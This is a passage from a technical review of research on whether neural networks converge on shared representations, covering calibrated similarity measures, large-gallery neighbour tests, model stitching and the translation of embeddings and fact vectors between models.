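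Two model families did not follow this pattern. The smaller DINOv3 models were trained to imitate the largest one, and as their size increased, they became more similar to that teacher than to the other families. Parameter count is also a poor guide to convergence when the extra parameters don't help with the task. The larger PaliGemma models, for example, have bigger language components but the same vision component, and they were no better at physics.

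A follow-up from October 2026, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues), examined every layer of 36 models and found that larger models were no more similar than smaller ones after adjusting for model family and layer width. All 139 comparisons between instruments were above chance, even after a correction for picking the best layer. The width adjustment may partly explain why this result differs from those of earlier studies, since larger models usually have wider layers and correcting for width can also remove some of the effect of size.

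They also tested whether similar arrangements carry physical information in the same form. They fitted a linear predictor of redshift to a model's vectors for one telescope's images, then applied it unchanged to the same model's vectors for another telescope's images. They measured performance with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Within one telescope's data, the mean R² was 0.50. Across telescopes, it was negative for all 31 models, with a median of −1.43, even though all 31 had significantly similar neighbourhoods.

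The test is strict, because shifting all of one telescope's vectors by the same amount could make the predictions fail badly without changing the distances between those vectors. Still, the result shows that two representations can place the same galaxies close together even when redshift has to be read from them in different ways.

### Models of brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several groups have trained large models on EEG recordings, and Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, tested whether those models converge. They ran 14 models from five families on recordings of six people watching the same three hours of a television comedy. Each item was a short stretch of the recording, which they could also pair with the scene on screen and a written description of that scene.

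Recordings over time need a different chance baseline. Adjacent moments are similar in almost any signal, so two models can share nearest neighbours merely because both models' representations change smoothly over time. Ordinary shuffling removes this smoothness and so underestimates the chance level. Waehner and colleagues instead slid one sequence of vectors along the other, which misaligns the moments but keeps each sequence smooth.

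Capability was measured by how well a linear predictor could recover 16 standard features of the EEG signal, such as its power in various frequency bands. Within a family, models that scored better on this test were more similar to models from other families, on both the neighbour score and CKA. Models with more parameters did not always score better or show more similarity. In the NeuroLM family, the version with 1.7 billion parameters scored slightly worse than the version with 254 million and was slightly less similar to other families. The link between capability and similarity may partly follow from this choice of measure, because two models that preserve the same 16 features will share some structure for that reason alone.

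The raw neighbour score between one EEG family and the vision model DINOv2 rose with the size of the EEG model, as the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts. But the baseline rose about as fast, and the difference between the two showed no consistent increase. Without the baseline correction, the result would have looked like another case of convergence across modalities.

More capable EEG models were more similar to language models on CKA, but not consistently so on the neighbour score. Comparisons with vision models gave weaker and more mixed results. For galaxies, by contrast, the neighbour score rose with performance and CKA did not. Waehner and colleagues suggest that basic sensory features dominate the local neighbourhoods of EEG signals, while shared meaning shows up only faintly across the whole set, but they did not test this. With 14 models and six viewers, the difference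 could also be a peculiarity of the sample.

In both the galaxy and the EEG studies, representational similarity follows a model's ability more closely than its size. This fits the idea that models converge as they become more capable, but it makes "convergence with scale" a misleading label where larger models are not more capable.

### One endpoint or several

Networks can become more similar on average without all converging on a single representation. If they were moving towards two different representations, the networks in each group would become more similar to one another, which could raise the average over all pairs. A better test is to look for lasting groups among networks that perform equally well.

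In 2018, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10, varying the random start and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment. The networks' representations fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates, and one cluster was very unlike the other four. All 200 networks fitted the training data about equally well, and many were similarly accurate on new pictures. These were small networks on an easy task, so larger networks with more demanding training might not split this way. But Zhu and colleagues also found clusters among modern video models. Models trained on text were in one cluster and models trained without it were in another, though some, including DINOv2, were similar to members of more than one cluster.

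Another test of convergence is whether strong models have become interchangeable. In *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) combined the vectors of 22 existing models for the same galaxy images and compressed the result to 1,024 numbers. The combination beat all 22 models on 19 of 21 measures of the galaxies' physical properties and shapes, and it improved as the researchers added more models and more varied architectures. Combining the models should have helped very little if they had already reached a common representation.

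Smith and Sourav's interpretation is more favorable to the hypothesis. They regard each model as a noisy view of one common structure, so combining models averages out the noise. But the gain could equally come from models that hold different information about the same galaxies. Repeating the exercise with increasingly large models could help distinguish these explanations. If the models are all converging on the same representation, combining them should help less as they get larger.

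## What survives calibration and larger datasets

Huh and colleagues' evidence that vision and language models grow more alike consists mainly of raw scores on 1,024 captioned pictures. Larger models tend to have wider layers and more of them, and either can raise a raw score when the similarity hasn't changed. Each picture also has few close matches in a collection that small, so two models can pick the same neighbours while agreeing on little detail. In 2026 several groups repeated the comparison with corrected scores, much larger collections and newer models. Part of the trend survived, but the groups disagree about which part.

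### Wide layers and deep models

If two networks assign each item an independently drawn random vector, they have nothing in common and their similarity score should be zero, but linear CKA gives a higher score. The diagonal of each kernel holds each item's inner product with itself, which is large. The other entries are inner products between different items, and these are small by comparison because random vectors in a wide layer are nearly orthogonal. Both kernels therefore share a pattern of large diagonal entries and small ones elsewhere, which raises the CKA score.

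Gröger and colleagues show that the chance score is of order d/n, where d is the layers' width in neurons and n is the number of items. For two layers of pure noise with the same width, it is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.09 for 100 neurons, 0.5 for 1,024 neurons and 0.89 for 8,192 neurons. Real layers have lower chance scores because their neurons' outputs are correlated, so they vary in fewer independent directions.

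Measured CKA can be too high even when two networks are genuinely similar. In one construction, two networks share half of their variance, which gives a true CKA of 0.25, but the measured CKA approaches 1 if the layers widen while the number of items stays fixed. The neighbour score largely avoids this inflation because its chance level, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

Depth matters because Huh and colleagues report the highest score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. For M pairs of layers, Gröger and colleagues bound the expected maximum between unrelated networks by

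μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ reflects how much chance scores vary, and C is a constant. The bound grows slowly, but deeper models also tend to be wider, so their search starts from higher chance scores.

### Shuffling the captions

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues put the same pair of networks through the same procedure with the wrong captions:

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score, s.
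2. Shuffle the captions at random, using the same shuffle for every layer, and again keep the highest score.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times (200 in their simulations) and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the results exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Shuffling destroys only the link between pictures and captions, leaving each network's width, depth and internal geometry unchanged. Calibration keeps a perfect score at 1. In an invented example, a small pair of models with a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40 gets a calibrated score of 0.17. A larger pair with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.55 gets only 0.11, so calibration turns an apparent rise with size into a fall.

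They applied this procedure to 12 language models and 17 vision transformers on the original 1,024 pictures, which makes 204 pairs. The ratio of width to number of items ranged from 0.19 to 8. They then correlated each measure with the language models' capability ranking:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (as a similarity) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
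| Mutual k-nearest-neighbour score | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA (CKA restricted to shared neighbours) | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but Gröger and colleagues find no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with model size. They also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to items close together, and it showed no similarity after calibration. So the models increasingly place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

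On this basis they propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks with different objectives, data and modalities are "converging to shared local neighborhood relationships". The name comes from Plato's student Aristotle, whose *Categories* discusses things that exist in relation to other things. The hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, since agreement on all distances guarantees agreement on neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

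### A gallery of fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether these neighbourhoods are local. In a gallery of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1% or so. A photograph of a car may have the same few vehicles as neighbours in both models because the gallery contains nothing closer. With many more cars in the gallery, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption that names the same model of car. The neighbours would then differ, although both would be good matches.

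To test this, they kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and looked for neighbours in larger galleries, first a million Wikipedia pictures and then 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. They removed duplicates beforehand. These are the results for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA:

| Gallery | k | Share of the gallery that counts as neighbours | Neighbour score |
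|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 1% | 0.135 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.00007% | 0.008 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.000007% | 0.001 |
| 15 million | 150,000 | 1% | about the same as for 1,024 items with k = 10 |

A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, so it reflects some real similarity. It also means the two models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred.

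Agreement between any two models might fall as the gallery grows, so Koepke and colleagues ran the same experiment within modalities. With k = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on 59–62% of nearest neighbours at every gallery size up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 agreed on 35–45%. Scores within a modality fell by at most half, while the score between vision and language fell about fiftyfold. The score between modalities also fell with other models and when the researchers reselected the best layers at each gallery size. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores but did not prevent the fall. Text paired with video or audio showed the same pattern in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

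These results change the meaning of the calibrated neighbour score. With about a thousand items and k = 10, a "local" neighbourhood is coarse, so overlap mainly shows that both models group items into the same broad categories. Koepke and colleagues therefore think the local similarity that survives calibration and the global similarity that seems to vanish both reflect the same coarse overlap. The capability trend also depends on neighbourhood size. In the million-item gallery, better language models were no more similar to DINOv2 than weaker ones at k = 10, but they were more similar when k was 1% of the gallery.

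Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of the fall to this change of scale, since a fixed k covers shorter distances as a gallery fills up. They measured the neighbour score on sets of 256 to 16,384 pictures from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The median slopes imply that doubling the gallery cuts the score by about a third between vision and language models and by about 14% between vision models. The score hardly changes between copies of one language model trained from different random starts, whereas it would halve for unrelated models. The scale effect is therefore much larger between vision and language than within either, which supports Koepke and colleagues' view that the fine structure differs.

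### Several captions for one picture

The original test pairs each picture with one caption. In the full Wikipedia dataset, about a quarter of the images have more than one caption, and 7% of the captions belong to more than one image. The caption "Town hall", for example, appears more than two thousand times. Koepke and colleagues examined the effect of these multiple matches with CycleReward, a dataset that supplies 11 machine-written captions for each real picture and 12 generated pictures for each text prompt.

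Adding pictures to each prompt reduced the neighbour score from 0.119 to 0.012 at k = 10, and adding captions to each picture reduced it from 0.110 to 0.008. But CKA and RSA, computed from the same models, hardly changed. CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as pictures were added. The neighbour score falls because a picture's nearest neighbours are now other pictures of the same prompt, while the prompt has only other prompts for neighbours. Koepke and colleagues accept that this drop is a fault of the measure and not evidence against similarity. Because of it, neighbour scores from a dataset with one caption per picture can't be compared with scores from a dataset with ten.

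### How far longer captions help

Short captions could also explain the lack of fine similarity, since a language model can't arrange cars by pose if no caption mentions the pose. Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model describe ImageNet pictures in captions ranging from under 15 words to 1,000 or more. Similarity between vision and language models rose with caption length, then stalled at 100–250 words.

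They compared the level it reached with the similarity between two vision models looking at the same pictures, which they treat as a ceiling:

| Measure | Vision–language similarity as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA over all pictures | 51–58% |
| RSA within each class | 77–85% |

CKA is high because it depends mostly on a few large directions of variation. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the top three carried 80% of the weight. When Koepke and colleagues kept only those three, RSA was 0.75, and when they restored the rest, it dropped to 0.55. Restoring them barely changed RSA between two vision models or between two language models, so the other directions are not noise. Koepke and colleagues conclude that models within each modality represent fine detail consistently, but that the two modalities organise it differently. They borrow the biologist Uexküll's word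 *Umwelt*, meaning the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it.

The within-class figure fits this account less well. Differences between pictures of the same class are finer than most differences in the full set, yet the models come closer to the ceiling on them. For the average positions of whole classes, RSA is 0.79 between vision and language models and 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The ratio is about 84%, no higher than the upper end of the within-class range. On ImageNet, vision and language models therefore fall short of the ceiling at both levels, with no clear decline from coarse to fine differences. The large galleries are better evidence for such a decline.

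On the original 1,024 pictures, replacing the Wikipedia captions with longer and longer descriptions raised calibrated CKA to 0.82 and calibrated RSA to 0.64. Gröger and colleagues used the short original captions, which limited the similarity they could find. But their result is about whether global similarity increases with model capability, and similarity can be high without increasing.

### Pictures that models agree about

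An average over 1,024 pictures also hides large differences between them. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual pictures that produce the similarity. They took four large vision models with different training, rotated their representations of the Wikipedia pictures to match one another as closely as possible, and averaged the rotated representations to get a consensus. A picture's dispersion is the average distance between its position in each model and its position in the consensus, so it is low when the vision models represent the picture similarly.

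Similarity between vision and language models, measured by CKNNA with k = 10, was up to twice as high on the pictures with the lowest dispersion as on random or high-dispersion pictures. Removing the quarter of pictures with the highest dispersion raised similarity for every pairing of the four vision models with 12 language models, and removing the quarter with the lowest dispersion reduced it.

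Dispersion depends partly on the picture and not just on the models chosen. When Hosseini and colleagues built the consensus from three models, a picture's dispersion predicted how far the fourth model would deviate, with modest correlations of 0.21 to 0.43. Two of the four models were versions of CLIP, which learns from captions, so the consensus may favour pictures that are easy to describe in words. The study did not establish which features of a picture make the models agree. If they are simple features, such as a single large object of a familiar kind, that would fit the coarse interpretation.

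### Newer language models

If the original trend holds, language models released since 2024 should be even more similar to vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, 19 from Huh and colleagues' study and 36 newer ones, on the original 1,024 pictures. They fitted a straight line relating capability to neighbour score for the 19 older models and checked how well it predicted the newer models' scores.

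How well the line predicted the newer models' scores depended on the test of capability. It had some predictive value for HellaSwag and for predicting Wikipedia text (R² of 0.30 and 0.49). On four tests of reasoning and knowledge (ARC, GSM8K, MMLU and LogiQA2), R² ranged from −0.58 to −1.75, so guessing the newer models' average score would have been more accurate. Models that beat the best of the older group were no more similar to DINOv2. Additional training in following instructions or in reasoning does not explain the poor fit, because newer models without it also departed from the line. With calibrated CKA and RSA, the line failed on all six tests.

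This is good evidence against a simple rule that language models become more similar to vision models as they get better at reasoning. It is weaker evidence that similarity has reached a limit, because every comparison used a version of DINOv2, and a fixed vision model could cap the score. The levelling-off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, which makes that explanation less likely, but scores might still rise with a newer kind of vision model. The comparisons also include no language models newer than 2025 releases such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS.

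### Neighbours, trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues mainly compare a local score that ignores exact distances with a global score that depends on them, so the scores differ both in scale and in whether exact distances matter. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates these two differences by using a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It uses each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

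On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap was above chance for every pair after calibration and generally rose with model size. It also tracked the neighbour score very closely, with a rank correlation of 0.968. The researchers then required the models to agree on distances as well. They gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of

exp(−|log(distance in X / distance in Y)| / τ)

after putting both models' distances on a common scale. (This τ sets how strict the requirement is and has nothing to do with the calibration threshold.) If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.1, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap 35%. A stricter requirement lowers any score, so the more informative result is that the rise with model size also flattened, for neighbours and trees alike.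 The authors conclude that the main divide is between relations, which converge, and distances, which do so much less.

Shi and colleagues weaken the claim about global relations. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links always make up at least half of the tree. In their comparison of vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures shared nearest neighbours, which would account for the correlation of 0.968. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, overlapped more than expected by chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

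They also considered whether vision and language models might rank all distances in the same order and merely stretch the scale differently. If so, a flexible curve that preserves order should turn one model's distances into the other's. The curve removed almost none of the mismatch that a straight line left, so the models differ in which pairs of items they place further apart.

### Can calibration remove a real trend?

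Calibration removes the trend from CKA but not from neighbour overlap, which is odd if both reflect coarse structure. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that the highest CKA score under shuffling, which sets the threshold, tends to come from the layers that vary in the most independent directions, while the highest score with the correct captions may come from quite different layers. If the threshold rises with model size faster than the real score does, the calibrated score falls even though the raw score rises. Neighbour overlap is unaffected because every layer has the same chance level.

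They measured the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, averaged over vision models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score rose faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the model, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any model family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

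This falls well short of restoring the trend. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA comparisons include only three model sizes each, too few for statistical significance. Calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum still reversed the LLaMA trend, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The middle-layer trend in BLOOMZ also depended on preprocessing. Without Huh and colleagues' truncation of unusually large entries, it went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score, which makes it weak evidence for either side.

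### What the two sides accept

Shi and colleagues order the competing tests by strength in a lattice. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. The strongest test is agreement on all distances. It implies agreement on the order of the distances, which in turn implies agreement on every item's neighbours and on the spanning tree. The last two are on separate branches because neither fully determines the other. The Platonic hypothesis is that models agree at the top of this lattice, but its main evidence is neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

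None of the critics denies that the lower-level similarity exists. Gröger and colleagues say their hypothesis refines the Platonic one and is compatible with earlier reports of convergence. Koepke and colleagues accept that vision and language models share broad categories and that this coarse similarity grows with capability among the original models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* notes that a spanning tree captures only one kind of global structure. On the other side, Huh and colleagues had already granted that differences in content between pictures and captions limit the similarity.

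The dispute is about how much that limit matters. Koepke and colleagues argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so the shortfall that remains with very long captions is evidence against convergence. A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that even a thousand words leave out much of a picture, and that the hypothesis predicts a rise in similarity, whatever its present level. Koepke and colleagues found no such rise at fine scale in a gallery of a million, but they varied only the language model and left the joint scaling of vision and language models to future work.

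## Translating and exchanging representations between models

A similarity score measures how similarly two networks arrange the same items, but not whether one network could use the other's representation in place of its own. Ding and colleagues' deletion test showed that CKA can stay high even after a representation loses information that a classifier needs. Conversely, Bansal and colleagues point out that adding a thousand columns of random numbers to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, although the next layer could ignore them.

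*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the errors of a network combined from two models in terms of how well their kernels agree, so sufficiently similar representations should be exchangeable. Researchers usually want to infer a shared representation from a successful exchange, but that inference is much less secure.

### Stitching

Stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, connects the early layers of one network, f, to the later layers of another, g, through a simple map s:

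stitched network(x) = g_late(s(f_early(x)))

The researcher freezes both networks and trains only s, usually to reduce errors on g's task. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus g's own error. A penalty near zero means that g's later layers perform about as well with f's representation as with g's own. The map s has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues used the same linear map at every position in the image. As a check, they stitched an untrained network into a trained one, and the penalty was high.

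When networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts exchanged early layers, accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. When early layers from networks trained on ImageNet without labels replaced those of a network trained with labels, accuracy fell by at most about 5 points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, CKA similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but accuracy never fell by more than 3 points. Some layers were therefore almost interchangeable even though their CKA similarity was low.

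Stitching can also test the "more is better" prediction because it has a direction. Layers from a network trained on 25,000 pictures improved a network trained on 10,000. Layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the reverse. A symmetrical score such as CKA could show only that the two networks differ, not that one has a better version of the same representation.

### Describing items by their similarity to anchors

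A researcher has to train a new stitch for every pair of networks. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid this by changing the coordinates. They pick a fixed set of items as anchors and describe every other item by its cosine similarity to each anchor (the inner product divided by the lengths of the two vectors):

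r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₘ))

In the invented networks A and B from the first section, the apple's coordinates were (4, 1) and (−1, 4). With the orange and the car as anchors, its relative representation is (0.94, −0.08) in both. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a network's vectors leaves these numbers unchanged, so a later layer trained on one network's relative representations can use the other's without a stitching layer. Moschella and colleagues joined separately trained components this way, including an encoder trained on ImageNet and a decoder trained on CIFAR.

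They also compared FastText and Word2Vec, two older systems that assign a vector to each word, trained on different texts. In the original coordinates, the two vectors for a given word had a cosine similarity of about 0.01. With 300 randomly chosen words as anchors, the similarity rose to 0.86 across about 20,000 words, and a word's closest match in the other system was usually the word itself. The Jaccard overlap between the ten nearest neighbours was only 0.34 to 0.39, or roughly five shared neighbours out of ten. A word's position relative to distant anchors was therefore more consistent between the two systems than its set of nearest neighbours.

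The method assumes that two networks differ only by changes that preserve angles, and it requires knowing which anchor in one network corresponds to which in the other. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) extends the method to images and captions, but the approach still depends on some paired items.

### Translation without paired examples

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector, without using paired examples. If a cloud of points has an irregular enough shape, there may be only one good way to lay it over another cloud of the same shape, even when nobody knows which points correspond. Their Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that such a translation can be learned without pairs. This requirement makes it stronger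 than Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, but it is also narrower, since it covers only networks with the same objective and modality.

Their method, vec2vec, trains a small network that carries vectors from either model into a shared space and out again. It sees a million passages from one model and a million different passages from the other. Four kinds of loss guide the training:

- Adversarial losses train a second set of networks to tell translated vectors from real ones, and reward the translator for fooling them.
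- A reconstruction loss penalises changes to a vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own model.
- A cycle-consistency loss penalises changes to a vector that goes to the other model and back.
- A vector-space preservation loss penalises changes in the inner products between vectors.

The adversarial losses push the translated embeddings toward the target model's overall distribution, but a translator could satisfy them while mapping every passage to the wrong embedding. The other losses constrain the mapping further. For one pair of models, removing either the cycle-consistency loss or the preservation loss reduced the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

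For each translated vector, Jha and colleagues checked whether the nearest real vector in the target model came from the same text. These are the results for pairs of models built on different base networks:

| Texts | Candidates | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia passages, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |

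Translating between models built on the same base network, BERT, is an easier test, because their original vectors could often be matched to the right text without translation. This worked at least 99% of the time on the questions and Wikipedia passages, 89% on tweets and 59% on medical records. Cosine similarity is a poor guide here too, since a conventional matching algorithm produced vectors whose similarity to their targets was 0.67 to 0.85 but matched essentially no passages correctly.

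Translation was less reliable with CLIP, whose training includes images. The share of correct matches ranged from zero to 72%, depending on the other model and the direction. In another test, the researchers translated a text-only model's caption vectors into CLIP's space and used them to search 5,000 pictures. The right picture was among the top 16 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption vectors. Since CLIP had already learned to put pictures near their captions, this result doesn't show that a vision model trained without text would have a matching space.

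Training was also unstable. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators between unrelated models, and only three reached 80% accuracy, compared with 14 of 15 between related models. Chance cannot explain picking the right match from 8,192 candidates 80% of the time, so even three successes show that the two spaces have a common shape, although the failures mean it is hard to find without paired data.

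Some of the translated vectors were usable as well as close to their targets. When a tool reconstructed text from them, a GPT-4o judge found that the output revealed something about the original message for up to 80% of 50 emails. This test is lenient because the judge counted any leaked information, but the result is worrying for anyone who stores embeddings of private documents and assumes they are unreadable.

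### Matching pictures to words blind

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried the harder case of vision against language. They averaged a vision model's vectors over many pictures of each category and a language model's vectors over several descriptions of it. They then looked for the pairing π of pictures with names that makes the two sets of distances agree best:

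minimise over π: Σ (D_vision(i, j) − D_language(π(i), π(j)))²

If cats are close to dogs and far from aeroplanes in both models, the right pairing should have a low total. With ten categories there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough to check them all. Most combinations of models beat the 10% expected from guessing. DINOv2 did best, matching 80% of categories correctly on CIFAR-10 and all of them on a version with sharper pictures. The training method mattered more than the model's size. The researchers also built a picture classifier without training on labelled images, by grouping the pictures into clusters and matching the clusters to category names. It was right 51% of the time.

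The number of possible pairings grows so fast that the best available solver could guarantee the optimal pairing for only up to about 40 categories. For sets larger than ten, Schnaus and colleagues used the known correct pairing to select categories whose distances agreed well across the two models. Accuracy was high for many of these selected sets below 40 and fell as the sets grew. These results show that some groups of categories match well between vision and language models, but they don't show how well a random group would match. DINOv2's accuracy fell more steeply than CLIP's on one set of 100 categories, which fits Koepke and colleagues' view that vision models trained without text agree with language mainly on broad categories.

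Schnaus and colleagues gradually shuffled the correct pairing between pictures and captions. Similarity to the language model fell steadily for trained vision models and also, from a lower starting point, for untrained ones and raw pixels. They suggest this is because pictures of related things often share colours and backgrounds, such as green landscapes behind farm animals. Some of the agreement between vision and language is therefore present in the pictures before any learning.

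### Rotating a fact into another language model

The most direct test of exchange between large language models is *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), a study from Stanford's Hazy Research group that transferred single representations between models during factual recall. A recipient model given "The capital of Germany is" normally answers "Berlin". The researchers took a donor model's vector for "France", transformed it, and substituted it for the recipient's vector for "Germany". The transfer had worked if the recipient then answered "Paris". They chose layers where the vector acts as a key that later layers use to look up the answer, so the recipient still had to find the capital itself.

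The transformation is a rotation R and one scale factor s, with μ for each model's average vector:

new vector = μ_recipient + s · R · (donor vector − μ_donor)

R is the Procrustes rotation that brings the donor's vectors closest to the recipient's, and s gives the two sets of vectors about the same spread. A direct formula gives both R and s from fewer than 5,000 facts that the two models recall, without iterative training. For models with different widths, R also drops or adds dimensions.

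Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 models with 1.5 billion to 27 billion parameters. The data contained 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors, and the test used people and places that were not used to fit the rotation. The median success rate was 41%. Inserting the recipient's own vector for "France" worked 55% of the time, so the rotated vector was about three-quarters as effective. Random and shuffled rotations never succeeded more than 2.2% of the time.

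The median was 43% for the nine pairs of models from the same family and 40% for the 11 pairs from different families, so including same-family pairs did little to inflate the overall result.

Rotating from model A to B and then from B to C kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C, as expected if all three had rotated copies of a common arrangement. Rotations that used only 256 directions in each model kept 74% of the full accuracy, so most of what transfers occupies a small part of each vector.

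With rotated donor vectors, recipients also gave the right answer for 18% of the facts they stored but failed to recall on their own. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recall can fail because of a poor key rather than missing knowledge. This explanation holds only if the donor's vector does not already contain the answer.

### Working together on different information

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about stitching results. They could feed the outputs of late layers in one small image network into much earlier layers of another and still get high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch was not reproducing the representation that the receiving layers normally get.

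Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that stitching can succeed even between networks trained on unrelated tasks. They trained one network to name the colour of blank coloured squares and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They then stitched the first into the second, training the stitch so that the combined network output a particular digit for each colour. The combined network was 100% accurate at every stitching point, slightly better than the digit network's 99% on its own task, although the colour network had never processed a digit.

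They then replaced the first network with random noise grouped into ten clusters. This also worked in the digit network, and similar noise worked in the later layers of an ImageNet network. An ImageNet network stitched into the last layer of a birdsong recogniser scored 88%, compared with the recogniser's own 78% on birdsong.

Smith and colleagues attribute these successes to clustering. If the first network puts each category in a tight cluster, a linear map can move each cluster to where the second network represents some category, regardless of why the items cluster. Accuracy dropped when they spread the noise clusters out. They also stitched a digit network to itself so that it labelled each digit as the next one up, which worked especially well in later layers.

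In some of these experiments, *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* departs from normal practice by training the stitch on a task that the receiving network had never learned. But it found the same problem in the normal setup, using digits on coloured backgrounds where either shape or colour gives the answer. A network that relied on colour could be stitched into one that relied on shape. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) accepts that this is a failure of standard stitching, which it says happens because the method doesn't account for what each network ignores, and proposes a corrected test.

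This objection applies most strongly to Bansal and colleagues' results, because they trained their stitches on labels. Their check with an untrained network doesn't help much, since an untrained network would not form clean clusters either. Their evidence is stronger in early layers, where networks have not yet sorted pictures into categories. Smith and colleagues' noise and birdsong stitches failed at the earliest points of these larger networks, though longer training might have made some of them work.

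Moschella and colleagues' word-vector comparison is stronger evidence of shared abstractions than their stitched classifiers. A map that moves ten clusters to ten labels cannot match 20,000 individual words, and they did not fit a map to the answers. With the stitched classifiers, however, two networks that cluster the same categories for different reasons could still give similar cosines to the anchors.

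The objection is weakest against unpaired translation. Vec2vec is trained without labels showing which passages belong together, yet its translations have to identify individual passages among thousands. Its translator is a flexible, non-linear network, but without pairs that flexibility makes wrong answers easier to reach, as the versions trained without some of the losses showed. Still, the weak results on medical records suggest that the translation is partly specific to the kind of text it was trained on.

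Blind matching uses only distances, so a stitching layer can't create the agreement. But a vision model might place cats near dogs because both have fur and appear in living rooms, while a language model might do so because people write about both as pets. The distances would then agree even though the models used different information. The results for raw pixels make this a real possibility.

Cheng and colleagues avoid the main weakness of stitching by fitting the rotation to the recipient's vectors rather than its answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also distinguishes training a stitch on the task from matching the representations directly, and warns against using task-trained stitches to measure similarity. Cheng and colleagues did use answers to choose the layers, but on separate facts. An arbitrary reassignment of countries would fail their test,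 because the recipient has to produce the capital of the donor's country for countries outside the fitting data. The two vectors for "France" might still differ in every way that doesn't affect answers about these 16 kinds of fact.

### How much a successful rotation shows

A general linear map between two layers of 4,096 neurons has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers. It can send any 4,096 linearly independent items exactly to any 4,096 targets, so it can easily rearrange ten clusters. A rotation in the same space still has about 8.4 million degrees of freedom, but it is more limited because it cannot change the distance between any two items. It can bring France, Germany and Japan close to their counterparts only if the distances among the three are already roughly the same in both models.

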